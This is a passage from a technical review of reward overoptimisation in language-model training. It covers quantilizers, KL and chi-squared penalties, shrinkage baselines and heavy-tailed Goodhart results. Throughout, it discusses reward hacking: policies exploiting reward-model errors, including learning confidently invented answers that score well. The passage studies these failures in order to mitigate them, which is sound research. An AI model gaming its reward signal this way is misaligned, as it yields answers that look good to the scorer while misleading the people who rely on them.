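Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which chooses at random from the top fraction q of the reference policy's answers, ranked by score. To approximate one with q = 1%, a developer could sample 10,000 answers, keep the 100 with the highest scores and return one of those at random.

The quantilizer makes no answer more than 1/q times as common as it was under the reference policy. If harm is never negative and the reference policy's answers do an average harm of h, the quantilizer's average harm is at most h/q. This bound holds however wrong the scores are, and even if the developer doesn't know what kind of harm to expect.

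Demski's objections to priors support limits of this kind, because a developer who can't trust any prior to include the true reward function needs a safeguard that works without one. A quantilizer also provides the randomness that Demski wants as a defence against adversaries. The *AISC team report* turns to quantilizers and other "soft" optimisers for a similar reason, because an agent's beliefs may be wrong.

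The bound helps in the earlier example, where a flawed phrase inflates the score of one answer in 10,000 by ten points and the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers has an average true reward of only 1.1. With q at 1%, a quantilizer returns an answer containing the phrase about 1% of the time, and its average true reward is about 1.9 however many answers the developer samples. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers does slightly better, at 2.1, but the developer would have to know to stop at 1,000.

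A KL penalty doesn't cap the increase in an individual answer's probability in this way. With β at 2, the optimal policy uses the phrase in about 1.5% of its answers, but with β at 1 it does so in 69%. A developer who lowered β gradually might get little warning of this jump. The quantilizer also has a sharp threshold, because if the reference policy used the phrase in more than 1% of its answers, nearly everything the quantilizer returned would contain it.

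### What KL penalties do in experiments

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size with several KL penalty coefficients. At any given KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy had moved, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. A larger penalty made the policy settle sooner, so it worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training.

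The theory predicts the higher proxy score, since π\* has the highest average score of any policy at its KL divergence. The finding leaves the case for limits mostly intact, because stopping early is also a limit, and it avoids the downturn if the developer stops at the right time. But the finding is evidence against the idea that an explicit penalty finds better answers than early stopping.

Later work disagrees about whether explicit penalties improve on early stopping. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the conclusion that they often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead holds that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence, but may require more training steps. Wang, Du and colleagues found that looser penalties led to larger drops in the gold score, but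 early stopping might have prevented those drops just as well.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared KL penalties with several coefficients to a method that estimates which answers the reward model's training data cover. Under the KL penalty, the gold reward rose consistently only while the policy stayed near its starting point. The other method avoided overoptimisation at larger KL divergences. According to the paper, the region within a given KL divergence doesn't match the region where the reward model is accurate, so a KL limit tight enough to exclude every answer the model scores unreliably also excludes many it scores reliably.

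In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report that some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks where a program checks the answers. They warn that doing the same with learned reward models risks reward hacking. Their alternative penalises the size of the gradient, which measures how sharply the average score changes as training adjusts the policy's weights. This steers training away from narrow peaks in the score, where they expect the reward model to be wrong. In their experiments, it beat a KL penalty with a trained reward model, with rule-based maths rewards and with a language model as judge. Their theory assumes a simpler policy than a language model, and they acknowledge that it doesn't cover broad regions where the reward model is consistently wrong.

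Ackermann and colleagues also got better results on a summarisation task by resetting the reference policy during training, so that the penalty applied to the distance from a more recent model. This is a little hard to reconcile with the idea that the penalty works by keeping the policy near its original answers. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that PPO, which already discourages large steps away from a recent version of the policy, seemed to cause less overoptimisation this way than an explicit penalty on distance from the initial policy did, though they didn't know why. Changing the policy slowly may matter more than keeping it close to the initial policy, but these results are too few to establish that.

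### Keeping best-of-N close to the reference policy

Best-of-N has a built-in limit, since it makes no answer more than N times as common as it was under the original policy. But N is also the number of answers the developer samples, so searching more widely loosens the limit. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that lets the developer set the limit and the number of samples separately.

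Huang and colleagues measure a reward model's accuracy by its mean squared error ε² over the reference policy's answers. Best-of-N makes each answer at most N times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so the mean squared error of the answers it returns is at most Nε², and their average error is at most $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the bound on the average error is 0.5 for the best of 100 answers. They prove that in some cases the loss of true reward grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$.

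Their method replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared difference between π/π₀ and 1 over the reference policy's answers and halves the result. The best policy is then

$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers that score below λ never appear. Above λ, an answer's relative frequency rises in a straight line with its score instead of exponentially. With scores between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, no answer can become more than 11 times as common, whereas under a KL penalty the factor can approach 22,000.

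To sample from this policy, the developer draws N answers, uses their scores to estimate λ, and accepts each answer with a probability proportional to its weight in the formula. Increasing N brings the result closer to the same target policy, so the guarantee doesn't get worse. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right β, the loss is within a constant factor of the smallest that any method can guarantee. But the right β is proportional to ε, so the developer still needs to estimate the noise in the scores, which she had hoped to avoid by limiting the policy.

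Huang and colleagues tested the method on maths and science questions with four reward models and up to 8,192 samples per question. The benefit was clearest with the weakest reward model on school maths, where best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the language model alone, while the new method raised it by about 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N did slightly better on the same questions, raising accuracy by 13.1% compared with 12.4% for the new method. For one language model, Phi-3-Mini, the new method had the higher average in eight of 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the new method, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for each combination but kept N fixed.

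*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion about a softer version of best-of-N, which gives higher-scoring answers a better chance of being returned instead of always returning the top one. Always returning the top answer is preferable if the reward model makes no errors, but otherwise an intermediate degree of selection is best. The argument compares upper bounds on performance, so it is suggestive rather than conclusive.

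Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that Huang and colleagues' method is too conservative because it penalises all unfamiliar answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. (Adam Block is an author of both papers.) The formula does change an answer's frequency by a factor that depends only on its score, so it treats a correct proof by an unusual method just like nonsense with the same score. KL penalties and quantilizers share this weakness. Yu and colleagues prefer to subtract a separate penalty from each answer's score.

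### When the error is on a common answer

All of these limits assume that the worst errors are on answers the reference policy rarely writes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* examines what happens when they aren't, using a model with only five possible answers, so that every result is exact:

| Answer | Frequency under the reference policy | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
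| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A sensible limit on the policy works well with proxy A, which overrates the two rarest answers, d and e. The reference policy has an average true reward of 0.31. As β falls, the true reward of the KL-penalised policy rises to about 0.67, then drops to 0.40 when β reaches 0.05. Best-of-N peaks at about 0.68, then falls toward 0.10 as N grows. A quantilizer that samples from the top fifth of answers reaches 0.79, higher than either peak.

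Proxy B is exact for b, d and e and slightly too low for c, but it badly overrates a, the worthless answer that the reference policy already writes half the time. With this proxy, true reward falls as soon as optimisation begins, under both the KL-penalised policy and best-of-N. Even best-of-2 lowers it from 0.31 to 0.18. A quantilizer that samples from the top half of answers always returns a, so its true reward is zero. A policy can lose all its true reward while staying close to the reference policy, because always writing a is only 0.69 nats away, compared with 5.3 nats for always writing e.

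The same paper gives a bound on what closeness can guarantee. If the errors lie within a range of width M, the average overestimate under a policy differs from the average under the reference policy by at most

$$M\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}{2}}.$$

The bound limits only the change in the overestimate, and proxy B already overrates the reference policy's answers by 0.44 on average. The bound is also loose because, with M equal to 1, keeping the change below 0.1 requires a KL divergence of no more than 0.02 nats, while best-of-2 can reach 0.19. If the errors are heavy-tailed, no finite M exists, and KL penalties can fail altogether.

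However, errors on common answers are the easiest to find. A developer who had people grade 20 random answers would see answer a about ten times and learn that its score is meaningless. If she then lowered her estimate for a to match the grades, c would rank first and best-of-N would improve with more samples. With proxy A, there would be a 90% chance that none of the 20 answers was e, so she would need a limit on the policy to protect against an error she hadn't seen.

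## Does adding a prior make reward estimates more accurate?

Supporters of shrinkage claim that combining a measurement with a prior gives a more accurate estimate, on average, than the measurement alone. This is hard to check for a reward model because nobody knows the true reward of most answers. It is easier to check in reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, where a program marks each answer right or wrong and the unknown quantity is how often the language model gets a given question right. Researchers can measure this success rate almost exactly by sampling far more answers than they would during training.

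### Why training needs a success rate

The baseline that trainers subtract from each reward is usually the average reward of a few attempts at the same question, and it can be far off. If the true success rate is 30%, all attempts in a group of four will fail 24% of the time, making the baseline zero.

Training moves the model's weights in the direction $(r-c)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$, where r is the reward of answer y, c is the baseline, and $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is the direction that makes y more likely. Averaged over all the answers the model might give, the baseline contributes nothing:

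$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,c\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = c\sum_y \nabla\pi(y) = c\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y) = c\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The first step takes c outside the sum, which requires c to be the same whichever answer the model gives. A baseline that includes the answer's own reward breaks this condition, because the baseline is then higher when the answer is right. Averaging only the rewards of the other attempts avoids the problem.

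What a good baseline does is make individual updates less noisy. If μ is the true success rate and c doesn't depend on the answer, then

$$E[(r-c)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(r) + E[(c-\mu)^2].$$

The first term comes from the model's own inconsistency, and no baseline can remove it. Shrinkage can only reduce the second.

### Borrowing from other questions

Zeng and colleagues treat the other questions in a training batch as the source of a prior. Their baseline for one attempt is

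$$c = (1-w)\times(\text{average of the other attempts}) + w\times(\text{average over the other questions}).$$

They also estimate the weight w from the other questions, so no part of the baseline depends on the reward it is subtracted from.

For example, suppose the model gets one of four attempts at a question right, the other questions average 50%, and w is 0.4. (This is roughly the best weight if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1.) The other three attempts failed, so the correct answer's ordinary baseline is 0 and its shrunken baseline is 0.2. For each wrong answer, one of the other three attempts is correct, so shrinking raises the baseline from 0.33 to 0.40. Subtracting the baseline from the reward then gives 0.8 instead of 1 for the correct answer, and −0.40 instead of −0.33 for each wrong answer.

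To measure the accuracy of these baselines, Zeng and colleagues took versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from different points in its training. They sampled 128 answers to each question, treated the average as the true success rate, and compared it with baselines computed from small fresh samples. They also estimated the true direction of the training update from 256 answers per question. In a separate experiment, they trained a smaller Qwen model on school maths with five random seeds for each setting:

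| Attempts per question | Reduction in the baseline's squared error | Reduction in the update's error | Test accuracy, ordinary baseline | Test accuracy, shrunken baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.4% | 12.5% | 54.5% | 55.2% |
| 4 | 25.1% | 8.6% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 5.7% | 58.3% | 58.9% |

The prior made the estimates more accurate in every setting and helped most with the fewest attempts, as the theory predicts. The update improves less because most of its noise comes from the answers themselves. With a success rate of 50% and four attempts, Var(r) is 0.25 and the ordinary baseline's squared error is 0.083, so cutting that error by a quarter lowers the sum of the two by only 6%.

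The accuracy gains are smaller still. They are about two standard errors with two or four attempts and 1.4 with eight, so they are probably real but not certain. Using only the average of the other questions was less accurate than either method in the table, at 54.2%, 56.1% and 57.2% with two, four and eight attempts. This supports combining the prior with the measurement.

Zeng and colleagues report larger gains on other tasks. Compared with the ordinary baseline, accuracy rose by 2.3% to 5.5% on harder maths, about 4% on geometry problems with images, and 4.8% to 15.2% on logic puzzles.

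Another experiment tested whether the questions that supply the prior need to resemble each other. It used liar-finding puzzles and puzzles about reaching a target number by arithmetic, which the model solved about equally often. With w at 0.4, shrinkage reduced the variance of the update by 14.7% on the liar puzzles, 11.8% on the arithmetic puzzles and 5.3% on an equal mixture. So a prior from partly unrelated questions still helped, though less.

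Yu, Kothawade and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage*, apply nearly the same baseline to image generators. These generators turn random noise into a picture over a number of steps, and they train a small network to choose how to space the steps for each prompt. They try only two schedules per prompt, so each prompt's average reward is very noisy. Their proof that shrinkage lowers the baseline's error assumes normally distributed rewards and uses the ideal weight, not one estimated from data.

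Yu and colleagues also ran a simulation with unequal noise and occasional huge rewards, which violates the assumption of normality. Shrinkage still reduced the variance of the update, by nearly half with two attempts per prompt but by only about 3% to 6% with 16. In training, shrinkage beat both the prompt's own average and the batch average in all 20 combinations of image generator and number of steps. The largest gain was for Flux-Dev with five steps, which scored 29.2 with shrinkage and 26.5 with the prompt's own average.

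Those scores come from the same learned model of human preferences that supplied the rewards during training. The result shows that shrinkage helps a policy earn higher scores, but it is weaker evidence that people would prefer the images, because a policy that exploited the model's mistakes would also score well.

### Borrowing from earlier attempts at the same question

A training run often repeats the same questions, so a question's earlier results can serve as the prior for its next ones. But the model changes between repeats, and old results become misleading. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving older results less weight.

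Their method keeps two running counts for each question, α for correct answers and β for wrong ones. Both start at 1. When the model makes N new attempts and gets S of them right, the counts change to

$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + S, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + (N-S),$$

and the estimated success rate is α/(α + β). The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how quickly the method forgets. In Bayesian terms, the two counts describe a beta distribution, which is a standard way to represent a belief about a success rate.

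Suppose that γ is 0.5, the model gets two of eight attempts right on the first pass, and it gets five of eight right on the second:

| | α | β | Estimate | Raw success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 50% | – |
| First pass, 2 of 8 right | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 0.5 + 6 = 6.5 | 27.8% | 25% |
| Second pass, 5 of 8 right | 1.25 + 5 = 6.25 | 3.25 + 3 = 6.25 | 50% | 62.5% |

The second update is ordinary shrinkage. The old counts total 4.5 answers after discounting, and there are eight new answers, so the shrinkage factor b is 8/12.5, or 0.64. The estimate moves 64% of the way from the prior mean of 27.8% to the new result of 62.5%, which brings it to 50%.

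Whether 50% is a better estimate than 62.5% depends on how much the model has improved since the first pass. If it hasn't improved, the earlier results are useful evidence that five out of eight was lucky, but if it has, they wrongly pull the estimate down. Kim and colleagues measured this trade-off on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, again using 128 extra answers per question to approximate the true success rate. Their method's expected squared error was lowest, at 0.0083, when γ was 0.4. At that setting, it was more accurate than the raw success rate for up to 16 attempts per question. With γ at 0.95 or 1, it was less accurate than the raw rate because it gave old results too much weight.

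Kim and colleagues also compared it with three other ways of adding a prior:

- Laplace smoothing adds the same small number to the counts of correct and wrong answers, which pulls every estimate toward 50%. Its lowest error was 0.0108, about 30% higher.
- An exponential moving average mixes the new success rate with the previous estimate. Its lowest error was 0.0086, only about 3% higher.
- Empirical Bayes fits one prior to all the questions. It beat the raw success rate but had a higher error than the discounted method at its best.

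Laplace smoothing at its best also beat the raw success rate, so the discounted method's error must have been more than 20% below the raw rate's. The moving average came so close to the discounted method that using a question's history seems to matter much more than the exact formula. The discounted method's main advantage over the moving average is that it works well for a wider range of discount factors. The comparison with empirical Bayes is a little unfair because Kim and colleagues could pick the best γ after seeing the errors, while empirical Bayes needs no tuning.

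Training with the discounted estimates also produced more accurate models. Average accuracy on six maths tests rose from 26.6% to 30.0% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 49.0% to 51.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model. On three tests of general reasoning, it rose from 22.7% to 32.8% for the smaller model and from 51.5% to 59.9% for the larger one.

These gains probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because Kim and colleagues seem to have chosen γ using the same maths tests on which they report the gains. Other values of γ still beat the ordinary method in most cases, though with γ at 1 the smaller model did slightly worse than without a prior (26.3%). They repeated the tests of each trained model four times, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

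It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from more accurate estimates. When all eight attempts fail, the ordinary method subtracts a baseline of zero from rewards of zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. This happens 43% of the time if the success rate is 10%. With the counts from the first pass above, eight failures on the second pass would give an estimate of 10%, so each failed answer would score below its baseline and become less likely. Kim and colleagues consider this restored signal a key driver of the gains. A cruder prior that kept the estimate away from 0 and 1 could also restore it.

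Unlike Zeng and colleagues, they include the current answers in the estimate. This does little harm if the trainer only subtracts the estimate, because on average it multiplies the update by 1 − 1/(α + β), an 8% reduction in the example, without changing its direction. Their main experiments also divide by an estimated standard deviation, which changes how much each question counts. The gain doesn't depend on this division, since average maths accuracy for the smaller model rose from 28.0% to 29.9% without it.

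### Sampling noise and systematic error

These experiments are good evidence that a prior reduces sampling noise, the error that comes from judging a model by a few attempts. Reward models also make systematic errors, which have the same sign across a whole class of answers. With V for true reward and X for the reward model's error, the average score of m answers to one prompt is

$$\bar U = E[V] + E[X] + \text{sampling noise}.$$

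More answers and a good prior both make the last term smaller, but neither changes E[X]. If a reward model overrates confident answers to every prompt, its averages over other prompts and from earlier passes are also too high. Shrinking toward either average would make the estimate less noisy but would not remove this bias.

The experiments that use a program to check answers largely avoid this problem, because the reward is close to what the researchers care about. Apart from occasional checker mistakes, a maths answer that the program accepts is correct, so researchers only have to estimate how often the model answers correctly.

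A better baseline can't correct a systematic error in the reward model, since it changes only how noisy the updates are. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to a confidently invented answer and 0 to an honest admission of uncertainty, and the policy writes each half the time. The exact baseline is 0.5, and training with it makes invented answers more common. A less accurate baseline of 0.25 or 0.75 would have the same effect on average, with noisier updates. Wang, Du and colleagues saw policies learn this kind of invention from real reward models, and more accurate baselines would not have prevented it.

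Zeng and colleagues ran one experiment with a learned reward model, which was trained on 700,000 preference pairs. They used it to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how often that model's answers won comparisons on public benchmarks. Shrinkage raised the win rate from 55.3% to 56.7% on one benchmark, from 5.6% to 7.4% on a harder one, and from 20.2% to 23.4% on creative writing. Better baselines can therefore help with imperfect rewards too, at least while higher scores still mean better answers. But they report only win rates, which don't show whether overoptimisation started later or did less damage. In principle, less noisy updates could make answers start getting worse sooner, because the policy would reach high scores in fewer steps.

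### When a model's prediction is the prior

Correcting a systematic error requires some measurements that don't share it. People can supply these by grading answers carefully, but only for a small sample. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, by Li and Ignatiadis (2025), shows how to combine a few trustworthy labels with many predictions from a model that may be wrong.

One example is estimating the share of galaxies that are spirals in each of many regions of the sky. Only a few images from each region have trusted labels, but an image model can predict labels for the rest. The method first adjusts each region's labelled average for an unrepresentative sample. If the model predicts a higher share of spirals among the labelled images than among the unlabelled ones, the labelled sample probably contains too many spirals, so the method lowers the estimate. It then shrinks the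 adjusted average toward the model's average prediction for that region. It chooses the amount of shrinkage by minimising an estimate of the total error over all regions, so unreliable predictions get little weight.

A prediction can be a much better prior than a common average. Suppose the true averages have variance τ² across regions, the labelled averages have noise variance σ², and the predictions have a correlation of ρ with the truth. If everything is normally distributed, knowing the prediction reduces the prior variance to (1 − ρ²)τ², and the squared error after shrinkage is

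$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1-\rho^2)\,\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + (1-\rho^2)\,\tau^2}.$$

With both variances equal to 1, the labels alone have an error of 1, and shrinking toward a common average reduces it to 0.5. Shrinking toward a prediction with a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 0.26, but a correlation of 0.3 reduces it only to 0.48. These figures exclude the first adjustment, which further lowers the error by reducing σ². Li and Ignatiadis report that the full method beat both ordinary averages and earlier prediction-based estimates on simulated and real data.

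A developer could apply the same idea by using a reward model's prediction as the prior and human grades as the measurements. Suppose the reward model predicts that 90% of confident answers about obscure topics are acceptable, but people check ten and accept four. If such predictions are typically off by about 14 percentage points, the prior variance is 0.02. The noise variance for ten checks is about 0.025, so b is 0.44 and the estimate falls to 68%. If people checked 100 answers and accepted 40, b would be 0.89 and the estimate would be 46%. Collecting more human grades moves the estimate closer to the rate at which people accept the answers, while collecting more scores from the same reward model would not correct its error.

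The correction applies only to the kinds of answers that people have checked. In the galaxy example, every region has some labels, and the regions stay the same while astronomers study them. Training keeps changing the mix of answers a policy produces, so the developer would need people to grade the kinds that have become common since the last check.

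## Does the shape of the errors defeat shrinkage?

With independent normal errors, the expected true reward of an answer with score U is m + b(U − m), a rising straight line, so a higher score always means a better answer on average. Such noise explains why a winning answer's true reward tends to be lower than its score, but not why the gold score in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments rises and then falls. A fall requires errors of a different shape, which might have heavy tails (the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential) or vary in size with the quality of the answer.

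### How heavy tails undo selection

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) models optimisation as keeping only answers that score at least t, then raising t. It assumes that the true reward V and the error X are independent.

If the errors have thin enough tails, the average true reward of the selected answers grows without limit as selection gets harder. This requires that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows, where X is the error, and that the true reward V has a finite mean and no upper bound. Normal errors meet the first condition. Fewer than 1% of normal errors that are at least four standard deviations above the mean are at least five above it, so a very high score usually combines a fairly high true reward with a fairly large error.

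Selection fails in the limit under three conditions:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. This means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them is nearly always responsible for it.
- V has a much thinner tail than X, so that $t^p\,P(V>t)/P(X>t)$ approaches zero for some p > 1.

The average true reward of the selected answers then returns to E[V], the average without any selection. Thomas and Kwa call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the result is only as bad as picking at random. If V has the heavier tail by the same margin, extreme scores instead belong to excellent answers.

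El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, ask whether scores still correlate with true rewards among the top-scoring answers. They call Goodhart's law weak when this correlation approaches zero and strong when it turns negative. With true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 and power-law errors, the average true reward of the kept answers rises as fewer are kept, then drops sharply back to its starting level. For this case they suggest that keeping less than a fraction $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ of the answers can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between score and true reward. Even with a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is 14%.

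This rule depends heavily on the true reward having an upper limit. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang also gave the true reward a power-law tail, but a thinner one than the errors had, the harm appeared only beyond about the top one in four million answers. For log-normal errors, the true reward rises, falls and rises again in their numerical results, but they question whether the computation is reliable. Thomas and Kwa's theorem covers this case, so any second rise must be temporary.

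### What an extreme score is worth

These theorems describe the limit of extreme selection. If the true reward is normal with mean m and variance τ², a short calculation also shows what happens at ordinary scores. Let f be the density of the errors, φ the density of V, and p the density of the scores, so that $p(U) = \int f(x)\,\varphi(U-x)\,dx$. Since $\varphi'(v) = -\varphi(v)\,(v-m)/\tau^2$, differentiating gives $p'(U) = -p(U)\,(E[V\mid U]-m)/\tau^2$, and therefore

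$$E[V \mid U] = m - \tau^2\,\frac{d}{dU}\log p(U).$$

The posterior mean depends on the percentage rate at which the density of scores falls as the score rises. With normal errors, this rate keeps increasing, so the posterior mean rises without limit. With Laplace errors, whose density shrinks exponentially on both sides of zero, the rate settles at a constant and the posterior mean levels off. If both variances are 1 and m is 0, it levels off at 1.41, so scores of 10 and 50 give almost the same posterior mean. With tails heavier than Laplace, the rate slows toward zero and the posterior mean returns to m.

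If the errors are independent and their density f is log-concave, as it is for normal and Laplace errors, the posterior mean never falls as the score U rises. This is because, for any two true rewards v < v′, the ratio f(U − v′)/f(U − v) never decreases as U rises, so a higher score never makes the lower true reward more likely relative to the higher one.

When errors are independent of true reward, selection also can't bring the average true reward below that of a random pick, because an answer with a higher true reward is always at least as likely to pass the threshold. Independent errors therefore could not have caused the harm that best-of-2 did with proxy B in the earlier five-answer example.

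### When a high score is evidence of noise

The *AISC team report* contains an example in which correct shrinkage rejects the highest scores. Each answer's error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, which varies across answers, following an exponential distribution with mean 0.3. The developer sees each answer's score but not its s.

Suppose that true rewards follow a standard normal distribution. If the developer knew s, the shrinkage factor would be 1/(1 + s²). Since she doesn't, she has to average this factor over the values of s that are plausible given the score:

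$$E[V \mid U] = U \cdot E\!\left[\frac{1}{1+s^2}\,\Big|\,U\right].$$

A score of 1 gives little information about s, but a score of 10 would be almost impossible if s were small, so it is strong evidence that this answer's error has a large standard deviation. Numerical integration gives the posterior means below. The last column shows the developer's estimates from ordinary shrinkage if she knew only that the errors have an overall variance of 0.18, which makes b equal to 0.85.

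| Score | Correct posterior mean | Straight-line shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.54 |
| 3.5 | 2.28 | 2.97 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 8.47 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 16.95 |

The two columns nearly agree up to a score of 2 and then diverge widely. Only about one answer in 800 scores above 3.5, so the difference seldom matters for best-of-100. With 10,000 answers, the top score is usually about 5, but the answer that earned it is worth only about 1.7 on average. The developer would do better to return an answer that scored about 3.4, which is worth 2.3.

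Shrinkage changes the winner here even though all the answers share the same prior and noise model. The earlier conclusion that common shrinkage does not change the ranking therefore applies to linear shrinkage, which is correct for normal errors, but not to every correction based on a common prior.

The posterior mean can also fall as the score rises through ordinary values. In another of the team's examples, errors cluster tightly around −1, 0 and 1. If true rewards are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, a score of 0.4 usually comes from an answer with a true reward of about 0.4, but a score of 0.6 usually comes from an answer with a true reward of about −0.4 that the proxy has overrated by 1 point. A reward model that added a fixed bonus for some irrelevant feature would have errors like these.

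### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, extend the analysis to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They prove that if the scores of the reference policy's answers have a heavy tail and a finite mean, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

The proof moves a small amount of probability to answers with enormous scores. For example, if every score is at least 1 and exceeds t with probability $t^{-3}$, the reference policy produces a score above 1,000 once in a billion answers. Raising that rate to once in 1,000 answers increases the average score by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats. If the new policy instead produces scores above a million once in a million answers, the gain is the same and the divergence is about 0.00003 nats. With normally distributed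 scores of the same variance, an increase of 1.5 would require at least 1.5 nats.

If the true reward has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference policy can hardly change the average true reward, so nearly all of the gain in score is error. The usual formula for the best KL-penalised policy also fails, because its normalising constant Z is infinite. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training need not find one of these policies, since they are only one family among those that score well.

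Straight-line shrinkage offers no protection, because multiplying heavy-tailed scores by b leaves them heavy-tailed. The correct posterior mean does. Write $\hat V$ for E[V | U]. By Jensen's inequality, for any λ > 0,

$$E\!\left[e^{\lambda \hat V}\right] \le E\!\left[e^{\lambda V}\right].$$

If the true reward has a light tail, the right-hand side is finite for some λ, so the posterior mean also has a light tail, no matter how heavy-tailed the errors are. In the example with random standard deviations, the posterior mean never exceeds about 2.3. The theorem would therefore not apply to a developer who trained on correct posterior means.

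A developer could also avoid the problem by capping the scores. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents it, but they warn that a cap can distort the goal if the true reward is also heavy-tailed. For instance, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. A posterior mean avoids this distortion if the prior correctly includes such extremes.

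### What researchers have found in real scores

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia-based model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

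Since random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched for texts that Starling would score very highly. The best text they found was so unlikely under the Llama model that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats, yet this would raise the average score by less than 0.03. The theorem describes large gains in score for very little KL divergence.

They measured scores rather than errors because nobody knew the true rewards. Light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely, since heavy tails in V and X would otherwise have to cancel out. A more serious limitation is that a sample can miss rare errors. In the earlier example with a flawed phrase, one answer in 10,000 gets ten undeserved points, so a sample of 16,000 would contain only one or two such answers. Those errors are independent of V and technically light-tailed, so the theorem implies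 that true reward eventually grows without limit. Yet the winner's average true reward fell once most batches contained such an answer.

Later work has mostly agreed about the tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so its experiments use artificially heavy-tailed rewards.

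Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated the tail of the scores separately for each of 500 prompts, with 1,024 answers per prompt, and found that the tails ranged from light to heavy. Scores in that study run from 0 to 1, so a heavy tail means that many answers score close to the maximum. Thomas and Kwa use the term for a few answers scoring extremely high, so the finding doesn't contradict the other results. Hsu and colleagues use the estimates to decide how cautiously to choose an answer to each prompt, and report better results than with a fixed degree of caution. Their estimates describe the scores but don't measure how wrong the highest ones are.

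Such estimates are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied toxicity scores for text from four language models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to change the tail index, a standard measure of tail heaviness, by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The scores were probabilities, which pile up near 1, and this made the tails look very heavy, with an index between 0.9 and 1.2. After a logit transformation, which removes the upper limit, the index was between −0.18 and 0, which indicates a light tail. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in the index between two models takes about 31,000 prompts per model. The problem with probabilities doesn't affect Kwa and colleagues' measurements, because their reward models' scores had no upper limit, but they didn't run the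 stability checks Zhou recommends.

### Errors that depend on the true reward

If reward models have light-tailed errors, something other than heavy tails probably caused the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true reward are dependent, since a policy that selects for large errors may also pick up features that make its answers worse. They mention other possibilities, such as OpenAI's reward models having heavier tails than open ones.

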